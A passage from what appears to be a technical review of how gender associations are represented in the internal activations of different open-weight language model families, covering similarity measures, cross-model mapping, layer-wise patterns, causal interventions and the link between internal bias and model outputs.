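The other remedy is a permutation null, which works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the items in one model, so that "nurse" in the first might be paired with "plumber" in the second, and recompute the similarity. They repeat this 200 times and take a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

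s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If the observed CKA is 0.99 and τ is 0.988, the calibrated score is only 0.17. For studies that report the best-matching pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers and take the best pair again, so that the null scores come from the same search as the observed score. Prompts that belong to the same group also have to be shuffled together. If each occupation appears in six prompts, researchers should shuffle occupations, not individual prompts.

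Counting shared neighbours, as Wolfram and Schein do, is less sensitive to model width. By chance, two models of any width share a fraction k/(n − 1) of each item's k nearest neighbours. For ten neighbours, that is 0.5% among 2,048 texts but 20% among 50 occupations, so scores from a short list still need to be compared with a chance baseline.

### The debate over convergence

These corrections have changed the debate about whether separately trained models come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. If this were fully true, Llama and Qwen would be expected to have similar gender associations, and a difference between them would need a special explanation.

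Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with calibrated scores, using 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or exact distances.

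*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole set and depends on distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It joins all the items in each model by the shortest possible network, then takes the share of links that two models have in common. This measure correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.97 across the same 204 pairs of models. When distances also had to agree, both measures fell steeply, to about 6% of their original values under a fairly strict requirement. This evidence suggests that models converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but not on how far apart the items are.

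By analogy, families might agree more often on the order of occupations along a gender direction than on the spacing between them. But these results come from comparing language models with vision models, not Llama with Qwen. Comparisons between language models are more relevant, and their results don't all agree. Wolfram and Schein found shared neighbours across families. Hu and colleagues tested 23 base models from six families, using debiased CKA and a permutation null, and also found shared geometry, both in how words are arranged and in how they move when the context changes.

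Hu and colleagues supported this with a test on held-out words. They measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted between a neutral prompt and one about a topic such as feelings. They then held out a fifth of the words and predicted each one's shift in one model from the shifts of the other words, weighting each of the others by how similar its shift was to the held-out word's in a second model. The predictions were significantly better than chance. A model's similarity to Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model, also correlated more strongly with its general ability (0.78) than with its size (0.31).

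*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports the opposite for models from different families. It groups tokens into concepts by clustering their activations, then checks whether pairs of tokens grouped together in one model are also grouped together in the other. Qwen models of different sizes aligned strongly, but models from different families aligned only weakly. The disagreement may come partly from the methods, since clusters can differ even when the distances used to form them are similar. It is not yet safe to assume convergence when comparing families.

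### High similarity and opposite gender associations

Even strong convergence would provide little evidence about gender, because gender may account for only a small part of the differences between items. For example, suppose the activations of two invented models consist of two numbers, one for place of work and one for gender. Both models represent "she" as (0, 1) and "he" as (0, −1), so the gender direction in both is (0, 1).

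| Occupation | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
| Surgeon | (5, −1) | (5, 1) |
| Secretary | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| Programmer | (−5, −1) | (−5, 1) |

Every distance between two occupations is the same in both models, so RSA and CKA give a perfect 1.0. But profile agreement is −1.0, because each occupation that leans female in Model C leans male in Model D. Debiasing and permutation don't help, since the similarity is real. Adding "she" and "he" to the items only lowers ordinary CKA to 0.997, because place of work accounts for most of the geometry. CKA doesn't distinguish the two sides of the gender axis unless gendered words have substantial weight in the item set.

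A milder version occurs in practice. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared base and instruct versions of several models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. For Gemma 2 9B, the average CKA between corresponding layers was 0.94 on the gender questions. Yet on 2,074 of the 2,836 that didn't contain enough information for an answer, the base model picked one of the people described and the instruct model picked "unknown". A high CKA can therefore accompany a large change in how a model answers questions about gender, although this difference in output within one family doesn't show that the two versions encode gender differently.

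### Mapping one model's space into another

The third approach makes the strongest assumption, which is that a single transformation can turn one model's activations into the other's. It also offers the most direct comparison, because researchers can carry the gender direction from Llama into Qwen and see how closely it matches Qwen's own. Orthogonal Procrustes is the simplest version. If X and Y contain the activations of the same items in two models, it finds the matrix Q that minimises

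‖XQ − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition restricts Q to a rotation or reflection, as *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) explains. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. If the models have different widths, their activations must first be converted to the same number of dimensions, for example by keeping the same number of principal components. Rotation preserves distances and angles but can't correct differences in vector length. *StateBridge* (2026), which uses Procrustes to pass activations between models, therefore calibrates lengths in a separate step.

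A good fit on the items used to find Q proves little, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable values and 50 occupations can't determine them. In the example with two invented models, Procrustes fitted on the four occupations maps Model C onto Model D without any error, but it does this by reversing the gender number, so it maps "she" in Model C to "he" in Model D. Only a test on words left out of the fit reveals the mistake. For a gender comparison, researchers would fit the map on a large set of general text and keep both the gendered words and the occupations for testing.

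#### Shared anchor prompts

Kim and Han avoid fitting a map. They run the same 300 anchor prompts, drawn from 15 benchmark scenarios, through every model, subtract the mean activation and scale each result to length 1. They then describe any direction v by its cosine with each anchor:

u = Âv / ‖v‖

where the rows of Â are the scaled anchor activations. Whatever the width of the model, u contains 300 numbers, and the 17th always refers to the same prompt. The method assumes that the anchors occupy comparable positions in every model.

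For each of ten behaviours, including refusal, mathematics and gender bias, Kim and Han estimated a direction from 100 pairs of prompts by the mean difference. They then compared the directions between models in anchor coordinates. Averaged over the ten, the cosines among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi were 0.79, but those between Gemma and the other four were only 0.19. The gender-bias direction agreed less well than most:

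| Gender-bias direction | Qwen | Mistral | Phi | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | | | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Phi | | | | 0.32 |

The average for gender bias is 0.65 without Gemma, compared with 0.91 for refusal and 0.94 for mathematics. Race bias is similar, at 0.68 without Gemma and 0.20 with it.

These numbers are weaker evidence about gender associations than they appear. The direction contrasts BBQ prompts labelled as gender-biased with others labelled unbiased, rather than "she" with "he", so it may capture features of the prompts that have little to do with which gender they favour. The results for race suggest that it does. When a classifier was used to distinguish the ten behaviours in a model it hadn't been trained on, it correctly identified all of the gender-bias prompts in Mistral but only 1% of the race-bias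 prompts. In Phi, it identified 3% of the gender-bias prompts and 95% of the race-bias prompts. Kim and Han conclude that the two kinds of bias share one region of the anchor space.

They also chose each model's layer from seven relative depths to maximise agreement across families. The chosen layers lie at 3/8 of the depth in Llama and 6/8 in Qwen. Choosing layers this way probably raises the cosines somewhat, though averaging over ten behaviours reduces the effect of chance agreement on any one of them.

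The gender-bias direction had no clear causal effect either. Kim and Han built it from the other four models, transferred it to Mistral and added it to Mistral's activations at various strengths. Mistral named a person instead of choosing "undetermined" on 25% of BBQ questions without any change, 32% at the most negative strength and 44% at the most positive. A random direction gave 31% and 40%. Mistral's own gender-bias direction also raised the share at both ends, so the problem isn't specific to the transfer. By contrast, the transferred refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points from one end of the strength range to the other, compared with 3 for a random direction.

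Gemma's low cosines are hard to interpret. They are low for most behaviours, so they aren't evidence that Gemma treats gender unusually. They also contrast with Wolfram and Schein's finding that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B share many nearest neighbours, although that comparison used web text and a different measure. A few very large numbers in Gemma's activations may dominate the cosines with the anchors. Repeating the analysis with each number scaled by its typical variation would test this.

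#### Jointly trained dictionaries

A crosscoder learns a shared set of features that describe the activations of two models. Each feature has one direction in each model, and only a small number are active for any token. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a crosscoder with 131,072 features, trained on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Because the two models' tokenizers differ, the researchers first matched stretches of text that covered the same content, which gave 100 million pairs of activations.

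The lengths of a feature's directions in the two models indicate whether the feature is shared or specific to one of them. If a and b are the lengths in Llama and Qwen, a/(a + b) is near 1 for a feature found only in Llama and near 0.5 for a shared one. But training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models' activations, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features even where the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each model, 5% in their main example. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones. A shared gender feature in an ordinary crosscoder would therefore be weak evidence that the models agree, and a reserved gender feature would need checking before it counted as a difference.

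To check the match between the models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used directions that the crosscoder hadn't learned. They took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made its answers sycophantic in much the same way. The same procedure could translate Llama's gender direction into Qwen. Researchers could then score occupations in Qwen along both the translated direction and Qwen's own gender direction, and compare the two rankings.

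## What comparisons of open-weight families have found

Several research groups have each used a single method to measure gender in the activations of models from different developers. They found a gender signal in every model, and names and occupations mostly leaned the way stereotypes or employment figures would predict. It is much less clear whether two families put occupations in the same order, because none of these studies calculated profile agreement between text models. Besides family, the models also differ in type, since some are base models and others instruct models, and their sizes match only roughly.

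### A gender signal in every model

An and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Phi has 3.8 billion weights, about half as many as the others, and OLMo-7B is the only base model. For each model, they took the first principal component of nine gendered word pairs as the gender direction. It explains 32% to 42% of the variance among those words. If the differences between paired words were equally large and unrelated, each of the nine components would explain about 11%, so the gendered pairs have a good deal in common. Random word pairs in Llama produced no such dominant component.

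The direction also works on words not used to define it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of An and colleagues' classifier for 470 first names in all four models, broken down by the classifier's input. The table includes only names outside the training set.

| Model | Full activation | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.5 | 75.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
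| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 67.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 65.7 | 70.6 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

The first component beat the random direction in every model, by 13 points in Mistral, 15 in Phi, 25 in OLMo and 28 in Llama. In OLMo and Phi, this single score also did better than the full activation. The classifier trained on the full activation probably overfits, because it has thousands of weights and only about 330 names to learn them from. Its accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on the gender information in a model.

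Mistral is the exception, because its first component stands out less from the rest. An and colleagues suggest that its top two components together capture gender better. They tested the average of the two, which reached only 51.8%, below the random direction. But the average is still a single direction, and because the sign of each component is arbitrary, it could equally well have been their difference. A classifier given the two scores separately would be a fairer test. Without that test, it is unclear whether Mistral spreads gender over more directions than Llama does or the nine word pairs give a poorer estimate of its gender direction.

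Cyberey and colleagues also found a gender signal in all eight of their chat and instruct models, which have 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. In each model, scores along the best direction had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the gender the model gave in its answer. The prompts ask for the gender directly, with instructions such as "Identify the gender indicated in the statement", and many of the sentences contain explicitly gendered words. The high correlations may partly reflect the models' ability to report a gender they have just read.

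Neither study compared the spread of occupations with the spread along random directions. The closest evidence comes from Hai and Li, whose probe for words such as "man" and "woman" separated female-dominated from male-dominated occupations in GPT-2, BERT and Qwen, models that differ greatly in size.

### Which way names and occupations lean

In all four of An and colleagues' models, a first name's score rises with the share of women among the people who have that name. This suggests that the models would also agree with each other, but it doesn't guarantee it. If two profiles correlate with the same outside statistic at a and b, the lowest possible correlation between them is

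ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two models' profiles each correlate at 0.8 with the outside statistic, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. Correlating the two models' scores for the 470 names would give the actual figure and takes one line of code, but the paper compares each model only with the outside statistic and with the model's own output.

The same paper tests how occupations change the scores of names. Each prompt states a named person's occupation and then asks whether that person is male or female, so the name appears before and after the occupation. The occupation can affect the activation only at the second mention. An and colleagues compared the activations at the two mentions for 28 occupations, with "person" as a neutral baseline. In all four models, occupations with mostly women in the dataset's biographies moved names toward the female end, and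 those with mostly men moved them toward the male end. Names shared by many women and men moved more than names used mostly by one gender, such as "Mary".

When the name was strongly female or male, the occupation could still change OLMo's estimate, but it had little effect on the answer in the other three models. This might be a difference between families, or it might equally be a result of training stage, because OLMo was the only base model and the prompt was a question.

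In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) built directions for two stereotypes from social psychology, warmth and competence, by subtracting the average activation of words such as "unfriendly" from that of words such as "nice". They then scored 100 female and 100 male first names along each direction in twelve models. Because they compared the two groups of names within each model, the position of zero along a direction didn't affect the result.

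Female names scored higher on warmth in all twelve models, and male names scored significantly higher on competence in ten. In the other two, female names scored higher on competence (GPT-Neo) or the difference was not significant (OLMo-1B). GPT-Neo's result may be due to its small size, 125 million weights. Size is a less likely explanation for OLMo-1B, because several models of roughly its size (Gemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B, Bloom-1B7 and two versions of Llama-3.2-3B) all associated competence with male names.

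Agreement was weaker on narrower traits. Female names scored significantly higher on sociability in ten models and on morality in eleven, while male names scored significantly higher on ability in nine, agency in seven and status in six. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the names with nine gendered words per side, such as "sister" and "brother", only sociability showed a clear difference, and only in seven models. A test with so few words has little power, which may explain why the other traits showed no clear difference. Still, a comparison of families could give different results for names and gendered words.

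The only results for individual occupations in several model families come from Marin-Llobet and colleagues' tests with images. They used four vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-v1.6, whose language model is Mistral-7B. An image generator produced more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any that revealed the person's gender.

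They sorted occupations by the sign of the LALS score in the middle layers and by the gender the models guessed most often when forced to choose. Firefighters and construction workers were male on both criteria, and nurses and makeup artists were female on both. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had female-leaning activations, but the models usually guessed "male". No occupation had male-leaning activations and mostly female guesses. *Micro-experiment*, an informal test of Gemma-2-2B, also suggests that the model defaults to male, but it used only two short text prompts.

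This sorting pools the guesses of all four models, which hides some disagreement. Qwen2-VL guessed that 67% of the nurses were female and LLaVA guessed 42%, so their outputs associate "nurse" with opposite genders. Still, the two models' published percentages for the 15 occupations correlate at 0.95. Comparing their activations as directly would require each model's score for each occupation.

Images also introduce cues that a text prompt lacks. In Qwen2-VL, changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal, and nurses in pink scrubs produced more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue scrubs. Two models could therefore score "nurse" differently because they respond differently to clothing, even if they associate the occupation itself with women equally strongly.

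### How the signal changes over the layers

The families are more alike in how the signal changes across layers, as long as the method stays the same. In all eight models that Cyberey and colleagues tested, the correlation between scores and answers rises with depth. They selected layers at relative depths between 0.75 and 0.93, but the exact positions are not very informative because several late layers separated female from male answers almost perfectly. Estimating the direction by the plain mean difference instead moved the selected layer by up to eight layers in one model.

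The visual tokens in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study show a different pattern across layers. Male-leaning occupations lean male from the start and stay that way, often more strongly in later layers. The female signal for nurses and makeup artists rises toward the middle of the network and then partly fades. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it nearly disappears by the last layer, and in some cases the score ends up male-leaning.

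This pattern recurred in all four models, but its strength and timing varied. The late fall was steepest in InternVL2.5 and mildest in LLaVA, where female scores moved toward zero without crossing it. The female signal peaked around layers 12 to 16 of 28 in the two Qwen models (a relative depth of 0.43 to 0.57) and around layers 14 to 23 of 32 in LLaVA and InternVL2.5 (0.44 to 0.72).

When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations as text, without an image, the female signal for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew stronger toward the output. Language models therefore don't always suppress a female signal before they generate text. The researchers ran this check only on Qwen2-VL, so the difference between images and text may not hold in other families.

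A third pattern appears in encoder models, which read a whole text at once and produce activations for other programs, such as search engines, to use. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, studied two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and a newer encoder called JINA. Using nearly 400,000 short biographies, they measured how easily a probe could learn the subject's gender from each layer's activations. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who has the activations and retrains the probe as the labels arrive. The faster the probe learns from a layer, the fewer bits are needed.

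In every encoder, gender became harder to extract over most of the layers, then was easiest to extract in the last one. At the low point, it was harder to extract from the trained models than from copies with random weights. Those copies had learned nothing about gender, so the probe must have used traces of the words themselves, probably including pronouns. The recovery in the last layer is therefore good evidence that the encoders represent explicit gender similarly, but not much evidence about stereotypes.

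Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that the differences in warmth and competence were fairly stable across the layers of their four models, apart from reversals in some first and last layers. The four studies thus found a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a nearly flat line. Most of this variation comes from what the studies measured: answers about gender, ambiguous images, biographies, and stereotypes about names. Differences between families within a study are smaller, so it is risky to compare a Llama curve from one paper with a Qwen curve from another.

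Comparing layers by relative depth also has some support within a family. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in the answers of five Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but reports internal results only for three Qwen models. It scored each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) by whether it attended more to a stereotyped answer or to the opposite one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads that changed most are around layer 8 and layers 14 to 17 of 28. In Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, a reasoning model with the same architecture, they are around layer 20 and layers 35 to 38 of 64. The relative depths are nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.50 to 0.61 in the smaller model and 0.31 and 0.55 to 0.59 in the larger ones.

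Pearman and colleagues trained probes to predict which kind of answer a model would choose. The probes worked about as well at layers with little stereotyped attention as at layers with a lot, so the heads with stereotyped attention don't mark where the information is. Asking the models to reason step by step generally made the probes less accurate in Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ but more accurate in Qwen2.5-32B, so even models from one family can respond differently to the same change in prompt.

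### Whether the models use the signal

Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender direction at one layer and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the probabilities of female and male answers. Five of their models have 7 to 8 billion weights and come from different developers, so this is the best size-matched comparison of causal effects. The table gives the gap before and after removal, for their weighted direction and for the plain mean difference.

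| Model | Selected layer (weighted) | Before | After, weighted direction | After, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 of 32 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct (Mistral AI) | 27 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 29 of 32 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct (IBM) | 37 of 40 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 27 of 32 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

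Removing the weighted direction reduced the gap in all five models, by 41% in OLMo 2 and by 86% in Ministral. This apparently large difference between families depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the direction. In Llama, the reduction was 51% with the weighted direction and only 8% with the mean difference, so a small effect can mean that the estimate missed the direction the model uses.

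Cyberey and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that removal works better in models where the scores correlate more strongly with the answers. Removal cut the gap by half in Llama, where the correlation is 0.98, but by three quarters in Qwen-7B, where it is 0.88. They also call the gap a bias score, although a confident female answer is correct in a sentence about "she". They report scores for only one test with occupations and pronouns, and it used Qwen-1.8B, so it can't be used to compare families.

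Marin-Llobet and colleagues added a female direction to the visual tokens of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA for three occupations where the activations leaned female but the models usually guessed "male". In Qwen2-VL, the share of female guesses rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the strength. In LLaVA, it reached about 97% before the model's output began to degrade. Random vectors had little effect in either model. The direction can control the answer in both families, but pushing activations this far doesn't show how much the models rely on it without intervention.

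An and colleagues studied a related question without intervening. They put each of their 470 names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and had the models predict the occupation. For each occupation, they estimated one coefficient for whether the model was right more often for female names and another for whether names with higher gender scores raised the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi.

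The two coefficients would largely agree even if the model did not use its gender direction and responded to the names in some other way, because both coefficients use the model's output and the gender scores follow the real-world gender of the names. Those figures are therefore weak evidence that Phi relies on its gender direction more than Llama does. In Llama and Mistral, the internal coefficient also failed to detect some biased predictions, such as those for nurses, and wrongly indicated bias for physicians.

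#### Tracing the effect to parts of the network

Families differ most clearly in which parts of the network carry the effect. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older model from EleutherAI. Their test sentences come in pairs that share a subject, such as "girl" for gender, and differ in one later word, which fits a stereotype in one version and contradicts it in the other. They measured preference for the stereotyped version as the difference in average log probability per token between the two versions. A preference of 0.25 means the stereotyped version was about 28% more probable per token.

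They then used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, which reduced the preference, and ran the model again with one clean activation put back. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that returns:

NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In Qwen's base model, noise reduced the preference from 0.250 to 0.135. Restoring the subject's activation after the first layer recovered 77% of the loss, an NIE of 0.77. The other columns in the table show the effect of restoring only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks or only those of the attention blocks, over the first three layers (four in Qwen).

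| Base model | Clean preference | Share lost to noise | NIE, whole activation | NIE, feed-forward | NIE, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.241 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.250 | 46% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.236 | 44% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.180 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Restoring the whole activation had similar effects in all four models, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, but restoring only the feed-forward or attention outputs had very different effects across models. In Llama and Pythia, the feed-forward outputs alone recovered most of the lost preference, and the attention outputs recovered very little. Either was enough by itself in Qwen, while OLMo 2 needed more than either one alone.

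These differences are probably not specific to gender. In Yahia and colleagues' results, stereotypes about race and professions show broadly the same contrast between the families. Restoring only the outputs of some blocks also leaves the noise in the token's own vector, so the result may depend on an architectural property, the size of that vector compared with what the blocks add to it. The families may therefore use different parts of the model to handle many associations, including gender.

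The third column shows that more than half of the preference remained when noise obscured the subject, and 71% remained in Pythia. Some of what the test counts as gender bias must therefore come from other parts of the sentence, or from the stereotyped word being more common.

### What instruction training changes

The available comparisons suggest that instruction training changes a model's internal gender associations only slightly. This matters because a large change could make two instruct models differ even if their base models agreed. Yahia and colleagues found that after instruction training, the preference for gender stereotypes rose by 8.1% in OLMo 2 and by 2.2% in Qwen, and fell by 0.4% in Llama. Only the change in OLMo 2 was clearly different from zero. For gender, the natural indirect effect (NIE) in the base and instruct models differed by at most 0.07 at every layer and position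 they compared.

They also patched clean activations from each base model into a corrupted run of its instruct version, and the reverse. At the subject after the first layer, this worked as well as using the model's own activations, to within 0.01 in all three families. The two versions have nearly the same weights, which makes this result less surprising. The median cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices was 0.987 in Llama, 0.995 in OLMo 2 and above 0.999 in Qwen.

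The weights of the OLMo 2 instruct model had almost no similarity to those of the base model that users download by default. They closely matched a checkpoint saved at the end of an intermediate training stage, so Yahia and colleagues compared the instruct model with that checkpoint instead. Anyone who pairs a base model with an instruct model by name alone could mistake a difference between two training runs for an effect of instruction training.

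Larger models give similar results, though for fewer families. The female signal rose and then fell late in both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, but it fell less in the base version. Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer that pretraining creates the pattern and later training amplifies it. In Schuster and colleagues' study, the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B all associated female names with warmth and male names with competence. Bouchouchi and colleagues likewise report that alignment reduces gender bias in a model's output but not in its internal representations.

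Training that targets gender bias can have a similar result. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested several such methods on BERT and RoBERTa and found that some reduced bias in the output while making gender easier to extract from the activations. So two families may have much the same internal associations even if only one's output looks neutral.

### The evidence for each of the six claims

The studies provide much stronger evidence for some of the six meanings of "consistent" than for others. The gaps in the table apply only to the studies in this section.

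| Claim | Evidence across families | What none of these studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| A gender signal exists | Found in all four models of An and colleagues and all eight of Cyberey and colleagues | Whether occupations spread out more along the gender direction than along random ones |
| Items lean the same way | Occupations shift names in the same direction in four models (An and colleagues); female names lean toward warmth in twelve (Schuster and colleagues) | The lean of each occupation in several text models, with a stated zero point |
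| Items fall in the same order | Indirect only: name scores follow the same real-world statistic in four models (An and colleagues) | Profile agreement between text models |
| The signal follows the same course over the layers | Similar across families within one method (Cyberey and colleagues; Marin-Llobet and colleagues), but different between methods | The same occupations in text prompts, at matched relative depths |
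| The signal has the same strength | For images, the late fall is milder in LLaVA than in InternVL2.5 (Marin-Llobet and colleagues) | Strength in text models, relative to the length of each model's vectors |
| The signal has the same causal effect | Removing it reduces the gap in answers by 41% to 86% in five models of similar size (Cyberey and colleagues); different parts carry the effect (Yahia and colleagues) | The effect on pronouns for a shared list of occupations in several families |

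## What outputs reveal, and what can be said of proprietary models

Every measurement of activations described so far requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Outsiders can still measure bias in these models' output, and several studies from the second half of 2026 compare it across proprietary and open-weight models. Those comparisons are evidence about activations only to the extent that activations and output are linked, and outsiders can test that link only in open-weight models.

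### What outsiders can obtain

Text is the only output that every provider returns. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) compared ten models in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, using the ordinary website or app for nine and an API (a connection meant for software) for the tenth. Using the website or app reproduces what users experience, but researchers can't see any instructions that the provider adds and may not know the exact version. Microsoft Copilot, for instance, identified its model only as a member of the GPT-5 family. A provider may also change or withdraw a model during a study. Bolzoni and Capraro were partway through testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when the US Department of Commerce suspended access to it on 12 June 2026. Access returned on 1 July, and they could check whether the model had changed only by comparing its answers from before and after the suspension.

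Some interfaces have also returned probabilities for the few likeliest next tokens. These are more informative than text, because in most language models the difference between two log probabilities is itself a projection of an activation:

log P(she) − log P(he) = h · (u_she − u_he)

Here h is the activation at the last token after the final layer and a final rescaling, and u_she and u_he are the fixed vectors the model uses to score the two words. If a provider returned both probabilities, researchers would therefore learn one number about the final activation. They would learn nothing directly about earlier layers, and the direction in the formula may not match a gender direction estimated in the middle of the network. Without probabilities, researchers can sample many replies and count how often each word appears, but with 100 replies the standard error can be up to five percentage points.

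Even where probabilities are available, they may not help with chat models. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether a stereotyped place or activity affects the gender a model assigns to someone who merely passes by. It covered the base and instruct versions of four open-weight models, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study could compare pronoun probabilities only in the four base models. The analysis needs first-token probabilities, which ruled out Gemini, and the instruct models gave "she" and "he" almost no probability at the position tested. In the base models, a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" raised the odds of the stereotyped pronoun, compared with a neutral sentence, by an average factor of 1.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, 2.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 in Mistral-7B. The study could compare Gemini with these models only through its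 generated text.

Some companies sell access to embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, returns a vector of 3,072 numbers for each text. Researchers can estimate a gender direction from these vectors in the usual way, but the result describes the embedding model, not the company's chat model.

### Whether outputs can stand in for activations

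Older research suggested that a model's outputs can't reveal its internal associations. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias inside hundreds of trained models with bias in applications and found no correlation that held reliably across settings, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts. According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), such results led some researchers to doubt whether internal measures were worthwhile.

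Mismatched measurements may partly explain weak correlations between internal and output stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) describes an earlier study that measured internal stereotypes from the probabilities of paired sentences in one dataset, and output stereotypes from a classifier's labels for text based on another. A weak correlation between the two could therefore be due to the difference in datasets. Researchers have also used the term "intrinsic bias" for different things. Bouchouchi and colleagues point out that it is often applied to scores based on sentence probabilities, which are a form of output.

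Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the mismatch by using identical prompts for both measurements. They tested one instruct model from each of three families (gemma-7b-it, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on professions, sports and four control categories. Each model continued every prompt ten times, which gave 60 continuations per item. A larger Llama model then counted how many were female (F), male (M) or neutral (N), and the output bias of item e is

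bias(e) = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

If 48 of the 60 continuations for "nurse" are female, 2 are male and 10 are neutral, its bias is +0.77. For a category of n items with an average bias of μ, the output polarisation is

(1/n) Σ |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Subtracting μ removes the model's default lean.

Before any further training, "nurse" and "secretary" had output scores above +0.70 in Llama, while "electrician" and "butcher" had scores below −0.70. The latent scores followed much the same order. For professions, the rank correlation between latent scores and output bias was high from the earliest layers, whereas for diseases it was close to zero. The paper plots these correlations for all three models but doesn't state their values, so readers can't establish which family has the closest link. With only 14 professions, a rank correlation must also exceed about 0.54 to be statistically significant.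 Ablation provides stronger evidence of a link, as it reduced the output polarisation of professions in Llama from 0.44 to 0.08.

This result is compatible with the one from 2021, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues computed correlations across models, while Bouchouchi and colleagues computed them across items within one model. Suppose three models each have the occupations in the same order in their activations and their output. The rank correlation across occupations is then perfect in every model. Yet the model with the widest internal spread could have the narrowest spread in its output, if its developer had trained it to write neutrally. Outputs may therefore be useful evidence about the internal order of items in a proprietary model, but they are poor evidence about the strength of its internal signal.

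#### What happens when training changes the output

Bouchouchi and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. In Llama, the output bias of "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The output polarisation of professions and sports fell close to that of the control categories, though less so in Mistral. The latent polarisation of professions and sports in Llama also fell, but it stayed above the range for random directions. The fine-tuned model's latent scores correlated with the *original* model's output about as well as the original latent scores had, so the training left most of the internal order in place.

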